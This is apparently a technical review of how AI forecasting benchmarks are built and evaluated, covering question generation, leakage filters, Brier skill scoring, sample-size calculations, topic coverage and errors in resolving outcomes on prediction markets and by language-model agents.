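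Much of the filtering concerns dates, because the answer to a question may have been obvious before Al Jazeera reported it. One draft was about which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles on April 13, 2026. The organization had already named Mexico in January, and GPT-5.5, searching the web, concluded that a careful reader could have worked out the answer by November 11, 2025. By then Canada had lost its measles-free status, and the US and Mexico were the two other countries close to losing theirs.

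Goel and colleagues had the model look for the earliest date on which each question's answer became certain. They dropped questions whose answers were already clear before January 1 and moved the resolution dates of the others where necessary. A tester who works from articles should copy this step, because otherwise some questions measure only whether the forecaster can find old news. However, the model has the answer available when it estimates the date, and hindsight can make earlier clues look stronger than they were.

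Two more filters removed questions that were too easy or too hard. The first removed questions that models could answer confidently using only material from before July 2025. The second removed questions that models still couldn't answer in April 2026 with full web access, since the stored answers might be wrong.

Both filters are reasonable, but they change what the set represents. They tend to remove events that went as everyone had long expected, as well as obscure events that left little trace online. On 229 of the 330 remaining questions, none of four leading models ranked the right answer first. A set like this separates strong forecasters from weak ones, but a low score on it doesn't mean that a model would do equally badly on a random selection of news.

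### Questions with short answers instead of Yes or No

OpenForesight and FutureSim mostly or entirely avoid yes-or-no questions. A typical FutureSim question is who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, and the answer is Balendra Shah. The forecaster gets no list of options and must think of the candidates itself. When questions are written from articles, this format makes them less likely to give away the answer. A yes-or-no version would probably name someone, and a writer who has just read that Shah won is likely to name Shah.

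The format needs a different scoring rule. In FutureSim, an agent can name up to five outcomes for a question and give each a probability, as long as the total does not exceed 1. If p(o) is the probability given to outcome o, the score is

Score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²

where y(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The sum runs over every outcome that the agent named, plus the correct answer if the agent left it out. Goel and colleagues call this the Brier skill score. Higher is better, unlike the ordinary Brier score. A certain and correct forecast earns 1, a certain and wrong one earns −1, and giving no probability to anything earns 0.

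Their worked example is the winner of the 2026 Super Bowl, which was the Seattle Seahawks. Suppose an agent gives the Seahawks 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10. Its score is

1 − (0.55 − 1)² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725

If it had instead given the Chiefs 0.60, the Bills 0.30 and the Seahawks 0.10, it would have scored 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.26, because the penalties for giving the wrong teams high probabilities outweigh the credit for listing the right one.

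A simple case shows why good forecasters can have low scores under this rule. Suppose an agent names only one outcome, which has a true chance q, and gives it the probability p. It earns 2p − p² if the outcome happens and −p² if it doesn't, so on average it earns

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

This is highest when p = q, so an agent does best by reporting its honest probability, and the best possible average is q². If the most likely answer has a 30% chance of being correct, the best possible average is 0.09. An agent that overstates that chance as 0.70 averages −0.07, which is worse than giving no answer. Scores near zero are therefore normal on questions with many plausible answers.

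Short answers can also be graded wrongly, because the grader has to decide whether "Balen Shah" and "Balendra Shah" are the same person, or whether "early March" matches "March 6". FutureSim uses another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, as the grader. A tester should read a sample of its decisions, especially for answers with several common names.

### FABench's search for events that were still pending

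Wang and colleagues searched calendars and news from before the forecast date, trying to combine the speed of retrospective generation with the discipline of writing questions in advance. For recurring announcements, their agents worked through lists. The first release draws on 28 US economic series and the earnings of 45 large US companies, taken in a fixed order from lists published before July. An agent that knew which company had just had a surprising quarter couldn't easily add it to the set.

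The thresholds followed fixed rules, as in the British GDP question.

| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Economic statistics | The latest value as first published |
| Central banks | The interest rate in force |
| Company earnings | The midpoint of the company's own guidance or, without guidance, last year's earnings per share |
| Market prices | The closing price on June 30 |
| Weather | The same month of 2025 or the official normal |
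| Film openings | The opening of the preceding film |

The $56.6 million in the *Moana* question comes from the last of these rules. It is what the original animated film earned in its opening weekend in 2016.

Earnings and share prices tend to rise over time, so a rule that sets the threshold at an old value favors Yes. This may partly explain why 62% of FABench's questions resolved Yes. Agents that choose their own thresholds can instead try to make Yes and No equally likely, but they may miss by even more, as in Bosse and colleagues' set, where 29% of questions resolved Yes.

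To keep one story from dominating, Wang and colleagues also limited each family of related events to one main question and each theater of conflict to two. A separate agent without web search then reviewed the wording and judged whether the outcome had still been open on July 1. Of the 292 candidates, Wang and colleagues released 254, discarded 31 and left out 7 because they had no resolution.

An 87% acceptance rate is very high, partly because fixed rules leave less room for error than free drafting. But the reviewer came from the same model family as the writers and may well miss the same errors. Without search, it also could not check whether a named source existed, although the later search for outcomes would have exposed most such errors.

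The first release didn't fully follow this design. It involved some manual steps, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many questions their agents wrote with the outcomes visible. The number written in the first round is a rough upper limit. In that round, agents searched the open web for questions on geopolitics, sports, culture, weather and health. In the second round, which covered politics, technology, finance, the economy and some of the health questions, they could use only sources dated before July 1.

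The 254 written questions include 56 on the first four of those subjects and 21 on health. Between 22% and 30% of the written questions therefore came from agents that could have come across the outcome. It is unknown whether they did, or whether it influenced what they wrote. FABench users can score the two groups of subjects separately to see whether the ranking of the models changes.

The workflow can be used for months other than July. An earlier run produced 232 written questions for March 1, 2026, in the same nine subject areas. The design's main practical advantage is that a tester can choose a new forecast date whenever newer models have learned the old outcomes.

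### Metaculus's fast automated tournaments

Metaculus, whose human-written questions are often used as the standard of quality, also runs tournaments on automatically generated questions. Metaculus' *MiniBench* describes a series of these tournaments for forecasting bots, each lasting about two weeks. Developers can test a new strategy and adjust it based on its score before the next round, which the platform's longer seasonal tournaments don't allow.

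Metaculus says that this speed comes "at the cost of some question quality", and it mentions the length, diversity and quantity of the questions. It gives no measurements, so the size of the loss is unclear, but the admission is credible because Metaculus has reason to promote its own tournament. It is also consistent with the better ratings reported by Bosse and colleagues, who discarded almost nine in ten drafts. A series that needs new questions every two weeks has much less time to filter drafts, and its short deadlines rule out many interesting events.

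### Waiting time, cost and control

| Question set | Wait for outcomes | Questions kept | Could the writer see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | Almost four months | 11% of drafts | No |
| OpenForesight | None | About 10% of drafts | Yes, by design |
| FutureSim | None | 330 from more than 10,000 articles | Yes, by design |
| FABench, written questions | None for a past date | 87% of candidates | For up to 30% of the questions |

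The main disadvantage of generating questions in advance is that testers must wait for each new set to resolve. Bosse and colleagues had a short wait between drafting their first questions and resolving their last only because they limited the questions to events in 2025. Questions with a one-year horizon would have taken a year to resolve. Testers can reduce the problem by generating a set every month, so that after the initial delay a new set resolves each month.

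All of the pipelines cost money, even though no people write the questions. FutureSearch says running so many research agents is expensive, though still far cheaper than forecasting the same questions at an expert level. Resolving the questions adds to the expense. An expert who resolved a sample by hand averaged 13 minutes per question, so the full set of 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Questions from articles avoid most of this expense because the answer comes with the article, but they need more filtering to remove hints of the answer and events that nobody could have foreseen.

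The designs also differ in what the tester can control. When questions are generated in advance, nobody can choose one for its outcome, even if the agents can't be trusted, but the tester can't ask about past periods. Article-based generation allows that, though only for events that a newspaper later chose to report. FABench's rules give some control over both the period and selection by outcome, as long as the agents use only sources from before the forecast date.

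An instruction alone can't guarantee that. A safer version would give the writing agents a stored archive that ends on the forecast date and no other access to the web. The model that writes the questions would also need a training cutoff before that date, or its training data could include the outcomes.

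## Coverage of topics and time horizons, and the number of questions needed

The topics and deadlines in a question set limit what a backtest can establish. For example, a good score on football results and Bitcoin prices is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict court rulings. Topics and deadlines also affect how many questions the tester needs, since ten questions about one war provide less evidence than ten about unrelated events.

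### Topics on the platforms and in templates

Paleka and colleagues reprint a table from the ForecastBench paper that sorts 6,402 questions by topic and source. The table is an early snapshot from 2024, and its counts differ slightly from the question-bank counts given above. The platforms have changed since then, but the table is still useful because it applies one list of topics to every source.

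Sport accounts for 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions, and health for three. On Metaculus, the largest topic is science and technology, with 172 of 722 questions, and only 18 are about sport. Manifold's largest category is "Other", probably because anyone can open a market there on any subject. A tester who switches platforms therefore also changes the mix of topics in the test.

The sampling method also affects topic coverage within a platform. On Polymarket, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) counts 321,231 traded markets on sport, 206,491 on cryptocurrencies and 29,926 on politics. Buyers paid $8.7 billion in the sports markets and $6.7 billion in the political ones, so the average political market attracted roughly eight times as much money. A random sample of markets would include very few on politics, while a sample of those with the highest trading volume would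 include far more.

Kalshi covers some subjects much more heavily than Polymarket. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 38,058 finance markets on Kalshi and 2,648 on Polymarket. But testers have to select for these subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests models on 300 Kalshi questions. Of these, 28% are about sport, 18% about politics and 16% about entertainment, while only four questions are about economics.

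Template questions are even more concentrated. Of the 4,375 in the 2024 table, 3,220 come from the two ACLED templates on conflicts and protests. ForecastBench corrects this imbalance by drawing equally from its data sources. None of the template questions fall under politics or the arts.

### Topics in generated sets

The topics of generated questions depend on the seed texts given to the language models. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 seeds, of which 2,000 were recent news articles, most of them about events of the preceding two weeks. The resulting 1,499 questions are mainly about government, with 22% on regulation and policy and another 13% on US public policy. The war in Gaza and Iran's nuclear program, both prominent in the news at the time, together account for 182 questions.

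The other 500 seeds concerned the revenue of individual companies, but none of the twelve topics in the finished set is about companies. Questions about companies presumably ended up under regulation or markets, or failed the filters. The topic labels are approximate, because a program grouped the questions by similarity and GPT-5.2 then named the groups. For example, "US government and public policy" includes a question about homicides in Guatemala.

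FutureSim bases all 330 of its questions on Al Jazeera articles, and its topics reflect this single source. About half the questions concern international politics or war. Goel and colleagues consider this mix more representative of important events than the mix on prediction markets. That is fair for diplomacy, but business, health, technology, climate and several smaller topics together account for only 26 questions. Sport accounts for 75, a larger share than on Manifold or Metaculus.

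| Question set | Questions | Largest topic | Share on sport | Little or no coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2024 table | 914 | Sport (51%) | 51% | Health, environment |
| Metaculus, 2024 table | 722 | Science and technology (24%) | 2% | Arts, sport |
| Manifold, 2024 table | 372 | Other (41%) | 17% | Environment, health |
| Templates, 2024 table | 4,375 | Conflict and protest (74%) | 3% | Politics, arts |
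| Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | Regulation and policy (22%) | Under 7% | Science and technology, except space |
| FutureSim | 330 | International politics (28%) | 23% | Business, health, technology |

Prediction markets have few questions on subjects that don't interest traders, and question sets generated from news articles miss what journalists rarely report. The gaps in generated sets are easier to fill because the tester can choose other source documents. For questions about disease outbreaks, the tester could use health agencies' bulletins, whereas a prediction-market platform has only the outbreak questions its users asked.

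The choice of topics can also affect what researchers conclude about forecasters. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a backtest with 1,417 of the questions written by Bosse and colleagues. Human experts who examined the agent's worst forecasts found that its most serious errors were in judging the incentives of political and business leaders and whether they would act on their stated plans. Liptay and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the many questions about policy. The same agent would have had few opportunities to make such errors on a set made up mostly of questions about sport and share prices.

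### Why most questions resolve within months

Both sources mostly provide short-term questions. The 300 Kalshi questions all resolved within a 46-day span. The last deadline among Bosse and colleagues' questions was about ten weeks after the research began. FutureSim's questions resolved between 8 and 94 days after the simulated start. FABench's Polymarket sample from March 2026 included deadlines almost two years away, but the median deadline was 92 days away.

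Ten-year forecasts are hard to backtest. If a question's outcome is known in 2026, the forecast date must be in 2016, and today's models learned about the intervening decade in training. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* concludes that testers would have to wait ten years to measure accuracy over ten years. A tester could take a market question that opened in 2016 and set the forecast date in spring 2026, but the model would then be forecasting only the next few months. Generating new questions doesn't help either, because testers still have to wait for the outcome of a question written in advance, and a question written from an article can't be about an event that nobody has reported yet.

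Short and long horizons may call for different skills. Bosse and colleagues found that a forecaster can do well over ten weeks by assuming that a government will miss its announced deadline. The same assumption could lead to bad forecasts over five years, because the government may well carry out the plan in that time. Success on questions about the next quarter is therefore limited evidence that a forecaster can predict the next decade well.

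Even within a few months, the forecasting horizon can make a large difference to a model's score on the same questions. In an experiment with FutureSim, Goel and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 no news from after the simulated start, and its top answer was right on 17.9% of the questions. Accuracy rose to 24.8% when the model received new articles every day and could revise its forecasts, and to 31.2% when it was asked each question afresh one day before the question resolved.

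### The sample size for comparing two forecasters

A single outcome is weak evidence of how accurate a probability was. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 60% scores better on that question than one who said 70%, even though 70% was the better forecast. The tester needs enough questions for such luck to average out.

The most efficient comparison gives both forecasters the same questions and looks at the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If an event surprises everyone, both scores get worse, and much of that shared bad luck cancels out. The number of questions needed is

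n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where d is the true gap in average Brier score and s is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that if the forecasters are equally good, the test will wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d.

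Assume that s is 0.15. To detect a gap of 0.01, the tester then needs

(2.80 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² = 1,764 questions.

A Brier score gap of 0.01 is large enough to matter. By the decomposition given earlier, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off the true probability scores 0.01 worse on average than one who always states it. The gap is also about the size of the 0.009 improvement that Liptay and colleagues measured on BTF-2 between Gemini 3.0 Pro and its upgrade, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when both had the same research.

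The assumed value of s deserves scrutiny, because doubling it would quadruple the number of questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the standard deviation for a single question. Suppose that one forecaster states b, the other states p, and the outcome is y. The difference between their Brier scores is

(b − y)² − (p − y)² = b² − p² − 2y(b − p)

Only y is uncertain, so if the true chance of Yes is q, the standard deviation is 2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)). This equals 0.15 when two forecasters differ by 15 percentage points on an event with an even chance. At that value, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 1,392 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.01. Their figure is lower because they use a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement over the market. A tester who doesn't know in advance which of two models is better needs a two-sided test.

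Real comparisons give values above and below 0.15. The confidence intervals that Liptay and colleagues report imply about 0.13 for the two Gemini versions, 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.6 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.20 for Opus against Grok 4.20. The lowest value, about 0.08, comes from comparing two forecasters that each combine several agent runs. So 0.15 is reasonable for two different models but too high for two versions of the same system.

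Comparing two models on separate question sets takes many more questions than testing them on the same set. The interval that Bosse and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Pro implies that its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.23. With that standard deviation, detecting a gap of 0.01 between two models tested on different random samples would take about 8,000 questions per model.

### Related questions count for less

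The calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated, so an archive can look large enough even when many of its questions concern the same events. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 2.4 million Polymarket markets with both trades and a final outcome, but it also describes an analysis of US inflation in which 76 markets cover only 13 monthly figures. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, the 321,231 sports markets belong to 64,205 events, an average of five per event, and one event has 144 markets.

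If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between score differences within a group, then N questions are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, which is again an assumption, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The tester then needs 1,764 × 1.8, or about 3,200 questions. If the correlation were 1, all five questions would provide the same information, and the requirement would rise to 8,820.

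Stronger correlations occur in other AI tests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial equipment, contains about 45 questions for each rule. The correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.9, so several thousand questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Forecasting questions about one event are usually less correlated, but the example shows how misleading a raw count can be.

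Keeping one question per event avoids most of the problem. A tester who keeps whole groups should at least calculate confidence intervals by resampling events instead of individual questions. Jia and colleagues similarly resample whole markets in an experiment that observes each market at three points in time, which keeps each market's three observations together. With only 18 test markets, the 95% interval for the Brier score of the latest price runs from 0.10 to 0.23, which is too wide to rank most forecasters.

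### What existing question sets can detect

Human tournaments are too small for fine comparisons. According to FutureSearch, the best-known one, the Good Judgment Project, resolved about 500 questions in four years, and Good Judgment's superforecasters accumulated 554 questions in eight years. Metaculus has scored about 12,000 questions in its decade, many of them recent ones from its automated tournaments. The table applies the formulas above to these counts and to FutureSearch's two latest backtests.

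| Question set | Resolved questions | Detectable gap if questions are unrelated | Detectable gap with groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | about 500 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Superforecasters | 554 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| BTF-2 | 1,417 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| BTF-3, yes-or-no questions | 2,015 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Metaculus | about 12,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The last row is optimistic, because it would require two forecasters who had both answered every question on Metaculus over ten years.

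Liptay and colleagues state that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004, but that figure is too low for comparisons between two different models. If s is 0.15, then 0.004 is about one standard error on 1,417 questions, and a test would detect a true gap of that size about 17% of the time. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 11,000 questions. The smallest significant gap in their main comparisons of agents is 0.007.

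FutureSearch's results on the successor, BTF-3, support this. On 1,430 yes-or-no questions, four agents had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, and FutureSearch could not distinguish them statistically. But when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts with slightly revised versions, it found a statistically significant improvement of 0.0026. Most of the revised forecasts were close to the originals, so s was probably 0.03 or less. A sensitivity of 0.004 is therefore plausible for testing a small change to one system, but not for ranking rival models.

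BTF-3 has grown since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an earlier version with 1,907 questions. FutureSearch now lists 2,386, of which 2,015 are yes-or-no questions and 371 have numeric answers. Among nine forecasters on the current leaderboard, 29 of the 36 pairs differ significantly. A gap of 0.005 is significant between FutureSearch's combined forecaster and Claude Opus 5, one of its components, but not between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A benchmark's sensitivity therefore depends on which forecasters are compared, so testers should report an interval for each pair.

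Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions, so costs rise quickly. At FutureSearch's figure of about a dollar per agent forecast, comparing two agents would cost about $3,500 for a gap of 0.01 and about $22,000 for a gap of 0.004, before the cost of writing and resolving the questions. Comparing agents by topic requires even more questions. The 150 questions on court cases in the set by Bosse and colleagues can reliably reveal only gaps of about 0.034 or larger, so a ranking of similar models on legal questions alone would be mostly noise.

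FutureSearch proposes consistency as an additional measure, since it requires no outcomes and could work for long horizons. For example, an agent might give a 7% chance that Russia will invade Austria and an 8% chance that it will invade any European country other than Ukraine. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, but together they imply a chance of nearly 90% that Austria is invaded if any of these countries is. A language model looks for such implausible implications and revises the forecasts, and the measure is how much the probabilities change. Among nine agents on BTF-3, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.85.

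This is promising as a supplement, but the evidence covers only nine agents, and the accuracy figures come from questions that resolved within months. An agent that answers 50% to every question could also look consistent. Because a language model is used to judge what needs revising, an agent that shares that model's mistaken assumptions may score higher than it should.

### Why more questions from the same months do not help enough

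Some events, such as the 2024 US presidential election, affect many groups of questions. A ceasefire in Gaza could also change the answers to many of the 121 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set that are about the war there.

Paleka and colleagues use coin flips to show how such shared causes reward a forecaster who bets on one version of events. A hidden fair coin determines whether every flip in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Since nobody sees that coin, the honest forecast for each flip is one half. The table gives the expected logarithmic score per flip, where lower is better.

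| Forecast of heads for every flip | Series favors heads | Series favors tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average over the two cases but comes second in each. In a long series, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win. The Brier score gives the same order, with expected scores of 0.22 for the gambler who guessed right, 0.25 for the honest forecaster and 0.33 for the other gambler.

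Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximize the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each forecast. It is unclear whether language models do the same. Even if they don't, when a tester compares many models with different biases, the top one may simply have been overconfident in the direction that events happened to take.

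Adding flips to the same series makes the wrong result more certain, because it averages out the luck in individual flips but the hidden coin has still landed only once. When all the questions share a cause, the group in the formula for related questions is the whole set, and its value in independent questions approaches 1/ρ as N grows. In the coin example, the correlation ρ is 1/9, so a million flips are worth no more than nine independent ones.

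The correlation in a varied question set should be much lower, but even a small correlation matters when it applies to every pair of questions. With a correlation of 0.01, BTF-2's 1,417 questions would provide only as much information as about 93 independent ones, and adding more questions from the same months could not raise that number above 100.

Using several test periods with their own forecast dates, as mentioned earlier, helps if different events dominate each period. If the correlation is 0.01 within each period and zero between periods, 1,800 questions from a single period are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, while six periods with 300 questions each are equivalent to about 450. Few testers can use that many periods with the newest models, because the forecast dates must fall after the models' training cutoffs.

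## Errors, disputes and annulments in deciding outcomes

Adding questions to a backtest averages out luck, but it doesn't correct wrongly recorded outcomes, which researchers call label noise. If 3% of the outcomes in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, a set of 10,000 built the same way will have about 300 wrong outcomes. The error rate depends on who decides the outcomes and how carefully.

### Who decides

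On Manifold, the person who asked a question also resolves it. A site rule quoted by Paleka and colleagues allows Manifold to cancel a market or overrule a resolution that breaks its guidelines. Metaculus staff resolve questions on Metaculus, and Kalshi settles its own contracts. For generated questions, the outcome usually comes from the news article used to generate the question or from LLM agents that search the web after the deadline.

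Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, it has relied since 2022 on UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders settle disputes. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone first proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that one too, the token holders debate for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

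The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that a 2025 change restricted proposals to an approved list, initially of 37 addresses, although the documentation describes proposals as open to anyone. The list included employees of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, and users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. An approved proposer may therefore have been wrong almost 5% of the time, though challenges should catch many of those errors.

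Markets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down skip this procedure. A program compares the average price at the start and end of the period, and a tie counts as Up. These are probably the most reliable outcomes on the site, but few forecasters can predict them much better than chance.

Polymarket may also add "Additional context" to a market's rules after trading begins. The note can't change the question's basic intent, but it may refer to events after the forecast date. The tester needs the note to check the outcome, but should remove it from the text given to the model if it was added after the forecast date.

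All of this applies to Polymarket's international platform. ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) reports that the company's US exchange is separate, more centralized and overseen by a federal regulator. A tester who uses both should record which platform each question came from.

### Two disputes from 2026

In June 2026, traders disagreed about whether the United States and Iran had made peace. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, Dina (2026) traces the dispute to the contract's requirement that the peace be "permanent". The two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days, but the contract excluded temporary ceasefires.

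杨 reports in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that someone proposed Yes as the outcome on the Sunday night after the announcement. UMA token holders quickly objected, arguing that nobody had signed anything and that it was unclear whether the deal would end the fighting permanently. Supporters of Yes cited Pakistan's prime minister, who had called the deal an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

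Even a forecaster who predicted this agreement perfectly would have had to guess how token holders would read one word. Trading also continued during the dispute, so the price partly reflected bets on the vote. If the forecast date falls during a dispute, the tester shouldn't treat the price as a crowd forecast of the event itself.

Another dispute was over whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The market had come out as No twice, and traders protested. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed No in the final vote on June 3.

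These votes count tokens instead of people. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized by The Defiant (2026), found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. These findings don't show that any particular vote was wrong, but they make even a near-unanimous vote weak evidence that the outcome was right. Polymarket can't override the vote.

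Users complained about the system before these cases. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (August 2025) described a growing backlash from users, in the same year as a $237 million market on whether Ukraine's president Zelenskyy would wear a suit. Deciding outcomes centrally doesn't prevent disputes either. FutureSearch calls disputes endemic on both Kalshi and Polymarket, though it gives no figures.

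### How often traders dispute a market

Nearly 2,000 Polymarket contracts went through the dispute process in a year, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Outlook Money. April 2026 had 230 disputed contracts, up from 79 six months earlier. Polymarket has resolved hundreds of thousands of markets, so the disputed share is probably below 1%.

The share of disputed questions is likely to be higher among the high-volume markets that testers prefer. The April contracts had more than $1 billion in total trading volume, an average of over $4 million each, while the median Polymarket question in FABench had about $10,400. Some of that difference arises because a few huge markets can raise an average and because disputes attract further trading. Even so, testers who set a minimum trading volume to find well-written questions may raise the share of disputed ones.

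The dispute rate can differ from the error rate because traders may challenge a correct outcome in the hope of winning the vote, or leave a wrong one unchallenged if too little money is at stake. The smallest Polymarket market in FABench had $732 in lifetime trading, less than the usual bond for a challenge. A tester should flag disputed markets, report scores with and without them, and also check some undisputed ones.

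### How language-model agents resolved 1,499 questions

Bosse and colleagues provide the most detailed check of an automatic resolver. In January 2026, three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcome of every question in their set. Two shared a prompt, and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their answer stood. Otherwise, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

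The prompt required the agents to read the criteria literally and to find the source named in the question instead of stopping at a search snippet. Each agent had to list its links and search terms and write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. It also had to assume it had made one subtle mistake and describe where that might be. These records help a person find errors, and other testers could easily require them too.

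The process produced 436 Yes outcomes, 1,058 No outcomes and five annulments. The three Gemini agents did not all agree on 131 questions (8.7%). Even the two with identical prompts disagreed on 70, so running the same resolver twice would change some answers. The agent with the different prompt disagreed with each of the others on 100 to 102 questions, which suggests that varying the prompt exposes more doubtful outcomes than repeating it. When there was a Gemini majority, the tiebreaker agreed with it 74% of the time.

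All five annulments came from the tiebreaker. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias in Gemini 3 Pro against annulling questions. The prompt may also have contributed, because the published version gives "True" and "False" as the possible resolutions, with no separate option for annulment. A better prompt would offer "cannot be decided" as a third answer on equal terms with Yes and No.

To measure accuracy, an expert resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand.

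| Result of the check | Questions |
|---|---|
| Resolver gave the correct Yes or No | 95 |
| Resolver correctly annulled the question | 1 |
| Resolver gave the wrong outcome | 2 |
| Resolver gave an outcome but should have annulled the question | 2 |

Of the two wrong outcomes, one should have been Yes and the other No. The three questions that needed annulment all lacked the necessary data, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted its collection. If 3% of the whole set needs annulment, that is about 45 questions, but the resolver annulled only five. About 40 undecidable questions may therefore still be marked Yes or No, although a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

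From the four errors, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). The estimate is higher than 4% because their method first treats every possible error rate as equally likely. This in effect adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the sample, giving (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 4.9%. The same method estimates that 3.9% of questions need annulment (1.1% to 8.4%). For the two wrong outcomes alone, it gives 2.9% (0.6% to 7.0%).

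### Whether the questions are better than those on Metaculus

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system is better than Metaculus at producing clear, verifiable questions, because Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The figures suggest this but don't establish it, since the interval for the generated questions' annulment rate extends to 8.4%. If the true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would still contain three or fewer annulled questions about 4% of the time.

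The comparison also favors the generated questions. The pipeline kept only questions that got the top grade for clarity and that an agent rated "very certainly" resolvable by another agent. Metaculus doesn't select its questions for how easily an AI agent can look up the answer. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which gives sources more time to disappear or change their methods, while the generated questions covered less than three months.

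Different people also decided on the annulments. Metaculus resolves questions publicly, and forecasters may dispute the outcome. A single expert judged the generated sample and could have missed an ambiguity that a crowd would have noticed.

A fairer test would give the same experts a mix of questions from both sources, with similar topics and deadlines. If the true annulment rates are 4% and 8%, the experts would need to review about 550 questions from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 13 minutes per question, that would take about 240 hours. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to conclude that heavy filtering can bring generated questions to about the same annulment rate as a well-run platform.

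### Where automatic resolvers fail

Proving that something did not happen is often the hardest task. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there was none, but it is much weaker evidence for obscure events. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under either of two executive orders. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results to mean that the office had added no names.

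Missed events turn a true Yes into a recorded No. These errors help forecasters who lean towards No, and a few of them are hard to notice in a set where 71% of the recorded outcomes are No.

The sanctions list is also hard for agents to use because finding names in it requires a search form. In January 2026, most agents struggled to use forms, load content that appears only after a click, and find specific values in long PDF files. They often got the data from news reports instead, but sometimes misread those reports. Current agents may be better at using websites, so a tester should try the resolver on a few database questions before including many of them.

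Gemini 3 Pro also tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. On a question about whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website before the end of 2025, it found a "last updated" date within the period on the current page and resolved the question without further checks. That date shows when the page last changed, but not what changed. Opus 4.5 found archived copies from the right period under one prompt, and under another it concluded that it couldn't verify the answer. Testers who write questions in advance can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the page at the deadline.

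Having several agents vote reduces random mistakes but does little about shared ones. If all three Gemini agents rely on the same misleading snippet, they will agree on a wrong answer, and the question will never go to the tiebreaker. Using models from different companies for the first three votes would probably catch more of these errors.

### What wrong outcomes do to the Brier score

Error rates of a few percent seem normal. Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for a search-based resolver in one of their earlier projects. The effect on scores is easiest to see if we assume that each recorded outcome has the same probability η of being the opposite of the true one.

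Let d be the gap between a forecast and the true outcome, so the correct Brier score is d². If the recorded outcome is wrong, the gap becomes 1 − d. The expected score is

(1 − η)d² + η(1 − d)² = d² + η(1 − 2d)

A perfect forecaster has d = 0, so it scores η instead of 0. It scores 0.02 if 2% of outcomes are wrong and 0.05 if 5% are. On the Brier Index, these scores are about 86 and 78 instead of 100.

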